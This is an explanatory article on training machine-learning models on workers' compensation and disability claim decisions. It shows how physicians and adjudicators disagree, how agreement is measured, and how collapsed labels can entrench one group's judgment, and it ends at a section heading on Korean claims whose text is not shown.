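# Training AI on decisions about work injury and disability when the experts disagree

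## How a decision on a claim becomes a training label

Workers' compensation pays for treatment and lost wages when work has injured people or made them ill. Disability insurance pays people whose health keeps them from working, whatever the cause. In both, an *adjudicator* reads a *claim file* of medical reports, work history and statements, then approves or denies the claim. An adjudicator is anyone with authority to decide a claim, such as an agency examiner, a committee or a judge. Agencies and insurers hold millions of these decisions, and developers use them to train machine-learning models. The model receives a file, or a coded summary of one, and the developer treats the recorded decision as the correct output. A past official decision used this way is an *adjudicative label*.

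In *Deep Claim*, Kim, Sridharan and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on 2.9 million claims from two US health systems to predict whether health insurers would pay. Decisions on work injury and disability are harder to use as training labels because physicians and adjudicators who judge the same claim often disagree, and their disagreement partly reflects which side hired them or which institution they serve.

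### One claim, from the clinic to the database

Anna Berg is an invented claimant, a 52-year-old warehouse worker in Washington State, which has unusually detailed published rules. She lifts a 40-pound box and feels a sudden pain in her lower back. Her employer is self-insured, which means it pays its own workers' claims under the supervision of the state's Department of Labor & Industries.

Berg picks her own treating doctor, who finds muscle spasm and orders an MRI. The scan shows two bulging discs. The doctor writes that the lift caused the pain and that Berg can lift no more than ten pounds for now.

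The employer then orders an independent medical examination. The worker chooses the treating doctor, but the department or the self-insured employer generally chooses the independent examiner, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Medical Examiners' Handbook* (2024). Berg's examiner sees the same two bulges, attributes the pain to ageing, and thinks she could do light work.

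Both doctors can defend their reading, because the scan alone does not establish the cause. The review *Diagnostic evidence in suspected discogenic low back pain* reports that among people without symptoms, the share with disc bulging rises from 30% at age 20 to 84% at age 80, which favours the examiner. It also reports that among adults aged 50 or younger, bulges are more common in patients with back pain than in people without it, which gives the treating doctor some support.

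Instructions to examiners affect what reaches the claim file. Washington State's Department of Labor & Industries asks examiners for unbiased reports that neither overstate nor understate a worker's condition, and tells them to give no opinion on causation unless the claim manager requests one. When several examiners see a worker and disagree, they must confer and then consult a medical director. The report includes their disagreement, with reasons, only if it remains after both steps, so a conclusion recorded as agreed may have begun as a disagreement.

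The claim then goes to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries. The employer has 60 days to request an allowance, a denial or more time, and only the department can issue a denial. The department's April 2022 guidelines, *Claim Validity*, give three tests for an injury claim. The event must meet the legal definition of an injury ("a sudden and tangible happening, of a traumatic nature"), the worker must have been acting in the course of employment, and a medical opinion must state that the condition is more probably than not (a likelihood above 50%) linked to the event. Berg's claim easily passes the first two tests. The third depends on which doctor the claim manager believes. Suppose the claim manager believes the examiner, and the department denies the claim.

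Berg appeals to the Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals. The board does not receive the department's claim file, and the parties submit their own evidence, including live or recorded testimony. Berg's lawyer produces ten years of medical records with no back complaints. These records matter because, under Washington's "lighting up" doctrine, if an injury activates a condition that previously caused no symptoms and was not disabling, the employer is responsible for all of the resulting disability. The judge finds that the lift lit up Berg's worn discs and reverses the denial. The reversal does not show that the claim manager misread the file, because the judge had more evidence. If the case had continued, the superior court would have reviewed the board's record without hearing new testimony, and the court of appeals would have considered only whether substantial evidence supported the findings.

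Other states handle such disputes differently. In Oregon, when a party contests the findings on permanent impairment, a neutral physician with no earlier role in the case examines the worker. The Oregon Workers' Compensation Division's *Medical Arbiter Resource* reports more than 200 of these examinations a month. Neither party picks the physician, but the resulting label is still one doctor's judgment.

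Finally, somebody enters the claim in a database. NY Open Data's *NYSWCB Workers' Compensation Claim*, for example, has one row per claim, with the injured body parts as a list of codes. Berg's row might read "lower back, strain, allowed". It would leave out the first denial, the two medical opinions, the old records that decided the appeal and any sign of how close the decision was. *Position* (2026) describes a well-known mushroom dataset that lost information in the same way. Its labels are "edible" and "poisonous", and nobody can now tell which specimens were of unknown edibility.

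A denial is a less informative label than an acceptance because claims are denied for many different reasons, some of them not medical. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries lists denial codes for a worker who cannot point to a specific incident, a doctor who finds no causal link, an injury in a parking area, a duplicate claim, a claim sent to the wrong insurer, and a file with no medical report. A denial for a missing report expressly leaves the worker free to file again. One claim can carry several codes. In the department's own example, a warehouse worker with 20 years of heavy lifting, two small disc bulges and no particular moment of injury gets three, because the denial has to rule out both an injury and an occupational disease. If a developer labels all these denials "not work-related", the model will learn to treat a missing medical report as a medical finding that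 work did not cause the condition.

The input needs as much care as the label. If the developer pairs the original file with the result of the appeal, the label depends on testimony that the model never receives. If the developer adds the later documents, some of them reveal the outcome, which is called *leakage*. In Washington, for example, an examiner who thinks an already accepted condition is unrelated to work may write that the diagnosis was "administratively accepted". A model can use this phrase to predict an allowance without using the medical evidence, but the phrase would not appear in any new claim.

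### Four judgments inside one answer

Berg's "allowed" compresses four judgments that different people make on different grounds.

| Judgment | In Berg's claim | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical finding | Does she have muscle spasm and bulging discs? | Physicians |
| Causal judgment | Did the lift bring on the pain, or make it worse? | Physicians, then the adjudicator |
| Judgment of capacity | What work can she still do? | Physicians, vocational experts, the adjudicator |
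| Legal rule | What counts as a covered injury, and how sure must the adjudicator be? | Legislature and courts; the adjudicator applies it |

*Work-relatedness* means that work caused or materially worsened a condition, as judged under the standard of proof set by law. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries warns examiners that the state requires work to be "a proximate cause" of the condition, where some other states require "the proximate cause". In Washington, even a very small contribution is enough. Two physicians who agree that years of lifting contributed a little to a worn spine could therefore support an allowance in one state and a denial in another. A model that applied one state's labels to the other's claims would be wrong even though neither physician had erred. Doctors may also want 90% or 95% certainty before they act on a diagnosis, but examiners must set that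 habit aside because a claim requires only more than 50%.

*Work incapacity* is the degree to which illness or injury prevents a person from working, as the benefit scheme defines it. It differs from impairment. Washington gives the same permanent award to a classical pianist and a truck driver who lose the same finger, because it pays for the impairment and not for its effect on a particular job. A scheme that paid for lost capacity would treat them differently. Capacity also can't be determined from a scan. The review *Re-examining the Disc-Centric Interpretation of Chronic Low Back Pain* describes a study that followed people with disc abnormalities but no symptoms. Physical and psychosocial working conditions, rather than the imaging findings, were important determinants of who later sought care or became unable to work.

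Coded records of US Social Security disability decisions can miss much of the information behind them. Desmet, Porcino and colleagues (2020), in *Development of Natural Language Processing Tools*, describe the agency's five steps: financial eligibility, severity of the impairment, a list of medical criteria, capacity for the applicant's current occupation, and capacity for work in general. Applicants who meet the medical criteria at step three receive benefits. For everyone else, the decision depends on function, meaning what the person can do, which is recorded mostly in uncoded free text. A database records an allowance at step three and an allowance at step five as the same "yes", although the two decisions address different questions and draw on different parts of the file.

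A developer can keep the judgments separate. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test of models on insurance claims, has experts break each decision into small rules that are true or false on the evidence. The rules feed into larger modules, such as whether the contract and the claimant qualify, which determine the outcome and the amount owed. Scoring at every level shows which rule a wrong answer came from. This method works well when the experts agree on the rules and the facts. But in Berg's case, somebody would still have to mark "the lift caused the condition" as true or false, and the two doctors would mark it differently.

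### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is a poor measure of how far two physicians see claims alike, because two people who both say yes most of the time will agree often by luck. *Kappa* corrects for this. Suppose two physicians judge the same 100 claims and each allows 60. They agree on 70: both allow 45, both deny 25, and they split on the other 30, with 15 going each way. Had each allowed 60% of claims without opening a file, both would have allowed 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% and both would have denied 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.52, and

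kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. These physicians' kappa was a little over one third.

Kappa depends on how often the raters allow claims. Two physicians who each allow 90 claims in 100 and agree on 82 have a kappa of exactly 0, since chance alone would produce 82 agreements. Kappa also doesn't show the direction of disagreement. If one physician instead allows 75 claims and the other 45, and all 30 disagreements run the same way, they agree on only 70. But chance agreement falls to 47.5, so kappa rises to 0.43. A claimant would much prefer the first pair, whose disagreements split evenly in both directions, yet the second pair has the higher kappa. Anyone who reports kappa for contested claims ought to report each rater's allowance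 rate beside it.

For numerical ratings, such as remaining work capacity in percent, the usual measure is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between claimants rather than from raters or chance. If differences between claimants contribute a variance of 200, stable differences between raters 50 and everything else 150, the intraclass correlation is 200 / 400 = 0.5. Some versions leave the variance between raters out of the total, which here gives 200 / 350 = 0.57. In those versions, a physician who rates everyone ten points too low doesn't reduce the correlation, so a reader needs to know which version a study used.

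Both measures require two or more people to judge the same claim. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) points out that organisations' records usually contain only one expert's decision per case, and that the assignment of cases to experts may be far from random.

### What a model learns from split decisions

Most models that predict a yes or no train on *log loss*. If the model gives probability *p* to "allowed", the penalty is −ln *p* when the recorded answer is "allowed" and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is "denied". Take *n* files that look alike to the model, of which adjudicators allowed *k*. The total penalty is

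−*k* ln *p* − (*n* − *k*) ln(1 − *p*),

and it is smallest where *p* = *k*/*n*. The best prediction is simply the proportion allowed. If several adjudicators decided those files, that proportion is the average of their allowance rates, weighted by how many files each decided.

Suppose strict adjudicators decide three quarters of such files and allow 30% of the ones they decide, while lenient adjudicators decide the rest and allow 70%. The model's best prediction of the probability that a file is allowed is 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.40.

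The weights depend on how many files each group decided, not on which group is right. If the lenient group had decided three quarters of the files, the same calculation would give 60%, even if every claimant's back condition were the same.

The 40% figure describes the office accurately, but applying a 50% cut-off to it denies all 1,000 claims. The adjudicators allowed 40% of them, and even the strict ones allowed 30%. Measuring accuracy, the usual test, would not reveal the problem. A model that denies every claim agrees with 600 of the 1,000 recorded decisions. A model that allowed a random 40% of claims would keep the overall allowance rate but would be expected to agree with only 520 decisions (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52). A developer who selects models by accuracy will therefore choose the one that denies every claim.

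*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that where people genuinely differ, developers should train a model to predict the spread of their answers instead of a single collapsed label. When each file has one decision, training with log loss over many similar files already recovers the spread, which is then lost when a cut-off turns the model's probability into a yes or no. When several people have rated each file, taking a majority vote before training discards information about the spread earlier, and no later choice of cut-off can fully recover it.

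The averaging result assumes a flexible model and plenty of data, so real models only approximate it. It also depends on which claims count as alike, and that is determined by the input. If the file names the office or the adjudicator, the model can predict 30% for one group and 70% for the other. Its prediction then depends on who decides the claim, which helps in forecasting but is hard to defend as a reason for a denial.

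### Four ways labels go wrong

The 40% in the example could have different causes, and the remedy depends on which. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split the error in a label into the difficulty of the case, the labeller's stable tendencies, and momentary noise from causes such as fatigue. They also distinguish tasks with one true answer from tasks where raters may give different but valid answers. For claims, four kinds of problem need separate names.

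*Random disagreement* favours neither side on average. The same adjudicator might decide the same file differently on another day. This kind of disagreement does little harm to a model. If every adjudicator wrongly denies one in five valid claims of a clear type, the model predicts an 80% chance that each such claim will be allowed. That is above the cut-off, so the model allows them all and is more accurate on these claims than any of the adjudicators it learned from.

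Adjudicators with *different thresholds* rank claims in the same order but require different strengths of evidence to allow them. This is a form of systematic disagreement, meaning disagreement that follows a rater's role, employer, institution or legal standard. For example, a strict group might require 60% confidence, while a lenient group that decides a quarter of the claims requires 40%. Only the lenient group allows claims between the two thresholds, so the model predicts a 25% chance that such a claim is allowed. A 50% cut-off then results in denial for all of these claims, which applies the strict threshold to everyone.

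Mixed thresholds also distort comparisons between people and models. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) shows that when decision-makers with the same information use different thresholds, their pooled record can look worse than if they had all used the same one, even if they read the evidence better than the machine does. A model may therefore appear to beat the average adjudicator only because the adjudicators' thresholds differed. One person's threshold can also vary. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (2023) distinguishes people who weigh false positives against false negatives in a fixed way from people whose weighing changes from case to case, partly because of information that only they can see.

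*Different criteria* go deeper, because the adjudicators are answering different questions. One asks whether the lift caused Berg's disc bulges. Another asks whether it made silent bulges painful. Each may apply a personal test with perfect consistency, and more data will only estimate the mixture more precisely. Somebody has to decide which question the law asks. (Even the same words can draw different answers, depending on whether they ask a person for a fact or for a verdict.)

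Some claims have *missing outcomes*, meaning no usable answer exists for them, because an earlier decision determined which outcomes anyone recorded. The technical term is *selective labels*. The Oregon claims file listed by the Open Data Network covers only accepted disabling claims from 2013 to 2022, so a model trained on it would have no examples of refused claims. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adds that an outcome is recorded only for the action somebody took. If the department denies a claimant treatment and she stays off work, the record cannot show whether she would have returned with treatment.

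Statistical methods can correct for some missing outcomes. *Using Artificial Neural Networks to Predict Claim Duration* (2026), which predicts how long work-injury claims last, treats unfinished claims as censored, so the model uses the time each has lasted so far as a minimum. This works because the unfinished claims are in the data. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the standard corrections fail when experts always make the decision that hides the outcome for some type of case, because there are no comparable cases with known outcomes to reweight.

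A developer cannot distinguish these four from a table of yes and no answers alone. The developer also needs the adjudicator's identity, second opinions on the same files, the stated reasons, and some follow-up of the people who were refused.

### When a model entrenches one side's judgment

Two groups of competent decision-makers sometimes disagree systematically about a class of claims. When they do, a model *entrenches* one group's judgment if its use moves decisions on those claims towards that group's answers and nobody with authority over the rule has chosen those answers on their merits.

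The definition of entrenchment compares decisions made with the model to decisions made without it. The example meets this definition because allowances fall from 400 in 1,000 to none as a result of strict adjudicators happening to have the larger caseload. A model that only displays "40%" to adjudicators who go on deciding as before changes no decisions, though whether people do go on as before is an empirical question. If a legislature adopts the strict threshold after debate and the agency builds a model to apply it, claimants may have good reason to object to the policy, but their dispute is with the legislature. Entrenchment can also favour claimants. If the caseloads were reversed, the model would allow every claim, and employers would pay for the 40% that people used to refuse.

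Agreement with past decisions can still be a good aim. Two workers with the same injury and the same job have a fair complaint if one is paid and the other is not because different people decided their claims. Employers and insurers also need to know what they will owe. Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *WAC 296-20-200*, a rule on rating permanent impairment, gives its objectives as less litigation and more certainty and uniformity. On the legal rule, some past decisions are also correct because of who made them. A published ruling of the Washington Court of Appeals that the Supreme Court has not reviewed binds the superior courts and administrative tribunals, whereas one radiologist's reading of an MRI scan does not bind the next radiologist. Sometimes the task is only to predict decisions. The hospitals that Kim and colleagues had in mind wanted to know what insurers would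 do, whether or not the insurers were right.

However, consistent decisions can still be wrong. Allowing every claim in the example would be as consistent as denying every one. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose learning from experts where they appear consistent, and acknowledge that this method assumes consistency indicates correctness. Experts may instead share a mistaken belief or a bias, and the recorded decisions alone cannot rule that out. A high agreement score is good evidence that a model reproduces the decisions of the office it learned from. Whether that office should allow three or seven in ten such claims is a medical and legal question that requires evidence beyond its past decisions.

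## How far physicians agree on work capacity and work-relatedness

The physicians whose reports adjudicators read are one possible source of evidence beyond past decisions. When researchers give several physicians the same interview or file and compare their answers, the physicians agree much less than lawyers, judges, insurers and the physicians themselves consider acceptable.

### Twenty-three studies in twelve countries

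In *Inter-rater agreement in evaluation of disability* (2017), Barth, de Boer and colleagues reviewed studies in which health professionals rated how much work a person could still do. They searched three medical databases up to March 2016 and kept 23 of 4,562 references. Each study had to use an overall rating of work capacity, not just ratings of single abilities such as lifting, and report how far the raters agreed, either as a statistic or in words.

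Sixteen of the studies came from insurance settings, where ratings include judgments based on the law. Seven came from research settings such as rehabilitation, where raters don't consider the law. Median agreement was 0.45 in the insurance studies and 0.76 in the research studies. Agreement in the insurance studies ranged from a kappa of −0.10, slightly worse than chance, to an intraclass correlation of 0.86. In the research studies, it ranged from 0.53 to 0.91. The medians are rough summaries because they mix different statistics, and the reviewers judged the studies too varied to combine into one estimate.

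The gap between the settings could mean that physicians disagree more about legal questions than medical ones, but it could also come from differences in procedure and in the claimants assessed. Researchers often record standard interviews and practise with their raters for a long time, which insurers seldom do. A research sample may also contain more people who are mildly or gravely ill. Raters can easily tell these two groups apart, and the intraclass correlation rises when claimants differ widely.

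Agreement was higher in studies where a standardised instrument, such as a fixed form or rating scale, guided the evaluation (P = 0.006 across all 23). But this compares different studies, and researchers who use such an instrument may also train their raters better. Barth and colleagues found no association between agreement and whether the complaints were subjective, meaning that a scan or blood test cannot confirm them. However, 23 studies are too few to rule out that physicians disagree most about subjective complaints, as many people would expect.

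In some of the insurance studies, physicians assessed real claimants, while in others they assessed actors or read short invented cases. The reviewers thought that ten of the 16 studies would or probably would generalise to real evaluations.

Some of the reviewers had ties to insurers. Regina Kunz, who led the team, disclosed in an interview, *Approval of Medical Disability Claims Vary By the Examiner*, that insurance companies partly funded her unit in Basel and that she took a part-time post at the Swiss accident insurer Suva after the team finished the manuscript. The conclusions don't obviously favour insurers. According to Medical Xpress' *High variability among experts when assessing claimants for work disability benefits* (2017), the team named insurers' conflict of interest in selecting their own experts as a promising target for reform.

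In the University of Basel's *Inability to Work* (2017), Kunz said that around half of disability claims worldwide are denied on the basis of independent medical evaluations. Many "denied" labels in a training set therefore rest on a medical opinion that a second physician might not have shared.

### Four psychiatrists for each claimant

Between 2013 and 2016, Kunz's group also ran two studies, RELY 1 and RELY 2, with people who had applied for Swiss disability benefits because of mental disorders. *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability* (Kunz, von Allmen and colleagues, 2019) describes the design. One psychiatrist interviewed each claimant on camera. Three others, assigned at random, watched the video and read a summary of the medical file. All four then independently rated the claimant's remaining work capacity from 0% to 100%, once for the last job and once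 for suitable alternative work. Swiss insurers use the figure for alternative work to calculate benefits.

The psychiatrists had all trained in what the researchers call functional evaluation. The interviewer asks what the claimant's job involved, which parts the claimant can no longer do, and how the symptoms interfere with the work. Each psychiatrist then scores mental functions and work-related abilities on a form before giving an overall percentage. Written descriptions of sample jobs give everyone the same idea of "alternative work".

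The two studies compare weaker with stronger training, since neither had an untrained group. In RELY 1, 19 psychiatrists rated 30 claimants after three training sessions, but government reorganisations stalled the project and an average of 404 days passed between training and rating. In RELY 2, 35 psychiatrists rated 40 claimants. They had twice as many hours of training, practised applying the same rating rules, and began rating an average of 41 days after training.

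| Ratings for alternative work | RELY 1 | RELY 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Standard error of measurement | 24.6 points | 19.4 points |
| Pairs of psychiatrists within 25 points | 61.6% | 73.6% |
| Claimants who received both 0% and 100% | 5 of 30 | none |
| Variance between claimants | 457 | 292 |
| Variance from psychiatrists' general strictness | 88 | 50 |
| Remaining variance | 515 | 328 |

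The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between one psychiatrist's rating and the average rating that many psychiatrists would give the same claimant. It is the square root of the sum of the last two variances, which for RELY 1 is √(88 + 515) = 24.6 percentage points.

An earlier survey had asked about 600 Swiss psychiatrists, medical experts, lawyers, judges and insurers how large a difference between two experts they would accept. The median answer was 10 points among insurers, 15 among lawyers and judges, and 20 among psychiatrists and experts. Kunz and colleagues used a more generous limit, one that three quarters of each group would not exceed. It was 25 points for psychiatrists and experts and 20 for everyone else.

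The survey can be compared with the ratings by converting its limit into a standard error. Because 95% of pairs of ratings should differ by less than 1.96 × √2 (about 2.77) times the standard error, a limit of 25 points requires a standard error of at most 25 / 2.77 = 9.0. The observed errors were more than twice that. Even in RELY 2, 95% of pairs would differ by anything up to about 54 points, so one psychiatrist could find a claimant 30% able to work and another 84%.

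Despite this disagreement, the psychiatrists rated their certainty about alternative work fairly high, at an average of 7.2 out of 10 in RELY 1 and 7.4 in RELY 2.

### Strictness and ranking

Suppose psychiatrist A rates three claimants at 20%, 40% and 60%, and psychiatrist B rates them at 40%, 60% and 80%. They disagree about every claimant but rank them in the same order, and subtracting 20 points from B's ratings removes the difference. Psychiatrist C rates the same three at 60%, 20% and 40%. C's average equals A's, but no adjustment for strictness can reconcile their ratings, because they disagree about which claimant is the most disabled.

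Most of the disagreement in RELY 1's ratings for alternative work was about particular claimants, as the variances in the table show. General strictness, the difference between A and B, accounts for 8% of the variance. The residual, which includes disagreements like the one between A and C, accounts for 49%. Removing every difference in strictness would raise the intraclass correlation only from 0.43 to 457 / (457 + 515) = 0.47 and lower the standard error from 24.6 to 22.7 points.

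Differences in strictness between psychiatrists mattered more when they rated work capacity for the claimant's last job. These differences accounted for 24% of the variance in RELY 1, and removing them would have raised the intraclass correlation from 0.38 to 0.50. In RELY 2 they accounted for only 7%, which suggests that the stronger training brought the strict and lenient psychiatrists closer together.

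The remaining variance is harder to interpret because it combines momentary noise with stable differences in how psychiatrists see a type of claimant. Kunz and colleagues suspect that the raters had different frames of reference. They give the example of chronic pain, where some clinicians firmly believe that patients with fibromyalgia cannot work and others firmly disagree. Clinicians on both sides would be consistent and sure of their answers. The researchers could have separated these stable differences from noise by having the psychiatrists rate the same videos again some months later, but each psychiatrist rated each claimant only once.

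### What the training changed

Psychiatrists agreed more closely in RELY 2, where the standard error of their ratings was 5.2 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 9.7), but they were no better at distinguishing claimants who could work from those who could not. They used a narrower part of the scale, rating fewer people as fully able or fully unable to work, so the variance between claimants shrank along with the errors. If psychiatrists gave every claimant 60%, they would agree perfectly, but their ratings would contain no information about any claimant.

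RELY 2's labels would therefore give a developer smaller errors in percentage points than RELY 1's, but would be no better for teaching a model which people are more disabled than others. The psychiatrists' training may not account for all of the improvement. Kunz and colleagues did not assign psychiatrists to the two studies at random, and 15 of the 40 videos in RELY 2 were the interviews from RELY 1 that had scored highest for functional interviewing.

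What happened in the interviews explains part of RELY 1's result. For *Functional Interviewing Was Associated With Improved Agreement Among Expert Psychiatrists* (2020), von Allmen, Kedzia and colleagues transcribed the first hour of all 30 interviews and divided the speech by topic into about 40,000 short segments. Ten of the 12 interviewers had told a colleague by telephone that they used the new method, but in at least half of the interviews, the psychiatrist never asked whether the claimant could still do the tasks of the previous job.

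The researchers then split the interviews into the 15 that covered the most work-related topics and the 15 that covered the fewest. The standard error was 20.6 points in the first group and 28.1 in the second. The intraclass correlation was about the same in both (0.38 and 0.40), so again closer agreement did not come with more consistent ranking of claimants. Psychiatrists also rated work capacity higher in the fuller interviews, at 63% against 46%. It isn't clear whether the fuller interviews led to the higher ratings. As von Allmen and colleagues point out, an interviewer who has already concluded from the file that someone is severely ill may see less reason to ask about work.

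In a later analysis, *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting*, Kunz, Giezendanner and colleagues (2026) combined 280 ratings of 55 claimants from both studies. They expected psychiatrists to agree better on mental functions and on specific abilities, such as endurance or flexibility, than on the overall percentage, because psychiatrists specialise in mental health rather than the labour market. The intraclass correlation was 0.46 for the average score on mental functions and 0.26 for the average score on abilities in alternative work. The correlation for the overall percentage had been 0.45, so the psychiatrists agreed no better on mental functions or specific abilities.

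The psychiatrists also disagreed about what a given score meant for work. The form rates 13 abilities from 0 (no limitation) to 4 (complete disability), and its manual defines 1 as a limitation too mild to affect work capacity. But the psychiatrists rated the work capacity of claimants who averaged 1 anywhere from 5% to 100%. An average can hide a serious problem, since a person with two severe limitations and no others would average only 6/13 = 0.46. The researchers reply that such profiles are very rare, because people with one or two severe limitations nearly always have milder ones too. They mostly blame the training but admit they cannot tell whether the form would work with better-trained psychiatrists.

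Breaking a decision into smaller judgments, as InsClaimBench does with insurance claims, may not fix contested labels. It shows where physicians disagree, but in these studies they disagreed on both the smaller judgments and how to combine them.

### Treating doctors and insurers' experts

The RELY psychiatrists were all independent experts assessing claimants for social insurers. If experts in that role shared a tendency to rate claimants as more able, or less able, than other doctors would, comparing them with one another could not reveal it.

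Dell-Kuster and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing work ability*, studied 3,562 claims, mostly for musculoskeletal and depressive disorders, that reached a Swiss assessment centre over four years. They compared estimates of each claimant's work ability from the claimant, the treating physician and the centre's team of specialists from several fields. Claimants' and treating physicians' estimates were close, differing by an average of 1.3 percentage points for the last job and 11 for an alternative job. For the alternative job, the expert teams' estimates were 57 points higher than the claimants' and 46 points higher than the treating physicians'.

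Random disagreement cannot produce an average gap of 46 points in one direction. Two psychiatrists with RELY 1's standard error would typically differ by about 35 points on a single claimant, but differences in opposite directions would largely cancel. Over 3,562 claims with independent errors, the average difference would almost always be within about one point of zero. The disagreement is therefore systematic, and it corresponds to the physician's role.

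The study doesn't show which role produces the better answer, and the gap has several possible explanations. Torén and Järvholm (2014), in *Who is the expert for the evaluation of work ability?*, note that disability officers had referred these claimants because the earlier assessments were inconsistent, so the gap is probably larger than it would be among all applicants. They also note that insurers paid the experts, and consider it very likely that payment influences physicians. Their evidence for this comes from research in other fields, which shows that scientists with links to drug or tobacco companies judge those industries' products more favourably.

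An insurer could argue that a team of specialists can judge a hypothetical job better than a single family doctor, and that treating physicians may simply pass on what their patients tell them. A claimant could reply that the treating physician has watched the illness over time, and that an expert who finds someone fit for a hypothetical job doesn't have to find an employer who would offer it. The experts and treating physicians may even be using different definitions, since the experts rely on a legal concept of suitable work and a treating physician may be thinking of jobs the patient could realistically get.

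A difference in strictness could explain the gap, but the averages cannot show whether the two groups ranked the claimants alike. If they did, a statistician could make the averages match by subtracting 46 points from every expert rating or adding 46 to every treating physician's. The ratings give no basis for choosing which group's level to keep, though the choice would greatly affect benefits.

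### Whether work caused the illness

Physicians also disagree about causes. Occupational asthma is asthma caused by something at work, such as flour dust in a bakery. *Agreement in diagnosing occupational asthma by occupational and respiratory physicians* (2009) describes a British study in which 104 specialists in occupational medicine or lung disease read summaries of possible cases and scored the likelihood of occupational asthma from 0 to 100%. They had only the case histories in the first phase, and were also given test results in the second.

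The two specialties gave similar average scores. Occupational physicians averaged 52.1% and respiratory physicians 50.0% from histories alone, and 46.1% and 41.5% with test results. Neither difference was statistically significant. But physicians within each specialty showed only limited agreement, as measured by intraclass correlations. Replacing one specialty's labels with the other's would therefore change the average label little, and any single physician's label would still be unreliable.

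The average scores fell by 6.0 points among occupational physicians and 8.5 among respiratory physicians once test results were available. These averages are close to the 50% threshold that many compensation schemes use. If many individual scores are also close to it, a drop of a few points changes many answers from yes to no. The same physician could then give a case opposite labels depending on whether the test results were in the file, and a developer who saw only "work-related" or "not work-related" could not tell whether the physician had seen them.

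Some differences did depend on the physician. Physicians who had registered in 1986 or later were more likely to diagnose occupational asthma. In the second phase, men were 4.5 times as likely as women to diagnose it (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 6.0). That looks like a difference in threshold, meaning how readily physicians make the diagnosis. The result is surprising and has no obvious explanation, and the researchers examined several characteristics, so it would need replication before anyone corrected labels for it.

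Some of the disagreement may be about whether the patient has the disease rather than what caused it. Torén and Järvholm describe a study in which 14 specialists in childhood asthma classified eight patients who had asthma or similar symptoms, with a kappa of 0.29. If specialists disagree that much about whether someone has asthma, a single score for occupational asthma combines doubt about the diagnosis with doubt about whether work caused it. If the form had separate questions for the two, a developer could at least see which doubt was responsible for the disagreement.

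With mental illness, this separation also determines which doctors can check another doctor's judgement. *The validity and reliability of diagnoses of work-related mental ill-health* starts from occupational physicians' reports to a British surveillance scheme, which suggested that such illness was rising by around 13% a year. The most common diagnoses were anxiety, depression and "other work-related stress". The researchers used a network of psychiatrists to test those diagnoses for *concurrent validity*, meaning agreement with another accepted measure of the same thing.

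Psychiatrists are a sensible check on whether a person has depression, but less so on whether the job caused it, because occupational physicians usually know more about workplaces. If one specialty attributes depression to work more often than the other, it could be using a lower threshold for calling a case work-related. Making either specialty the reference standard would then treat the other's threshold as an error. Thresholds can also change over time. If physicians gradually became more willing to attribute distress to work, reports would rise even if the illness had not become more common, and a model trained on several years of reports would learn a mixture of old and new thresholds.

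### What more ratings and better forms can repair

Extra ratings help when physicians' errors are independent. Averaging *k* ratings of a claimant then divides the error variance by *k*:

reliability of the average = claimant variance / (claimant variance + error variance / *k*)

In RELY 2, the claimant variance was 292 and the error variance was 378 (50 + 328). A single rating therefore has a reliability of 0.44, and the average of four ratings has a reliability of 0.76. Kunz and colleagues cite 0.9 as the accepted minimum for psychological tests that inform decisions about individuals. Reaching 0.9 would take 12 psychiatrists per claimant. Five would bring the standard error below 9 points, which corresponds to the most generous limit in the survey. With RELY 1's larger errors, getting below 9 points would take eight.

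No insurer will pay for 12 psychiatrists per claim. A developer doesn't need that many for training, because independent errors also cancel across many similar files. In testing, though, errors in single ratings can make a good model look mediocre to a careless reader. Even a model that predicted every claimant's true average rating would have a correlation of only √0.44 = 0.66 with the ratings of a single RELY 2 psychiatrist.

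Averaging physicians' judgments does not resolve disagreement that stems from their criteria or roles. Adding more treating physicians and expert teams would only measure the 46-point gap between the two groups more precisely.

Better forms can help by making physicians collect the same information. In *Disability Assessment Interview*, Spanjer and colleagues (2009) had 27 Dutch insurance physicians use written reports to rate the physical limitations of the same 30 patients. Most of the patients had back or leg complaints. One group of nine physicians received medical information, another received the patients' detailed accounts of what they could and couldn't do, and a third received both. Physicians in each group agreed with each other about 80% of the time. Much of that agreement could be chance, because most answers fell into the same few categories, so the figure isn't comparable with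 a kappa or an intraclass correlation.

The groups did differ in how severe they thought the limitations were. Physicians who had only the patients' accounts recorded more serious limitations on 11 of 21 items than at least one of the other groups. Physicians with only medical information limited working hours in 27 of 270 assessments, and those with both kinds of information did so in six. In real interviews, each physician decides what to ask. Some of the apparent strictness in a database may therefore come from the questions physicians asked, and a standard interview could reduce this effect. A model has the same weakness, because its answer will depend on which kind of information the file contains.

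Another option is to have physicians judge less. Kunz and colleagues point to the Netherlands, where medical experts describe what a claimant can do and labour experts then look for matching jobs. Physicians then don't have to translate limitations into employment, a step they have little training in and on which the RELY psychiatrists varied widely. The 2026 results suggest that this would solve only part of the problem, because the psychiatrists' descriptions of abilities were also unreliable.

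The RELY research from 2019 to 2026 showed a modest improvement. Psychiatrists differed less from one another when they had stronger training or when their interviews covered more about work, but they did not become better at telling claimants apart in either case. Kunz and colleagues recommended in 2026 that trainers revise the course, check that psychiatrists follow the method in practice, and then measure agreement again. They describe the outcome as uncertain and write that, if agreement still does not improve, policymakers may have to change the law that ties benefits to these judgments, because that law promises equal treatment to people with similar limitations.

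## Korea's occupational disease claims: the agency and the courts disagree

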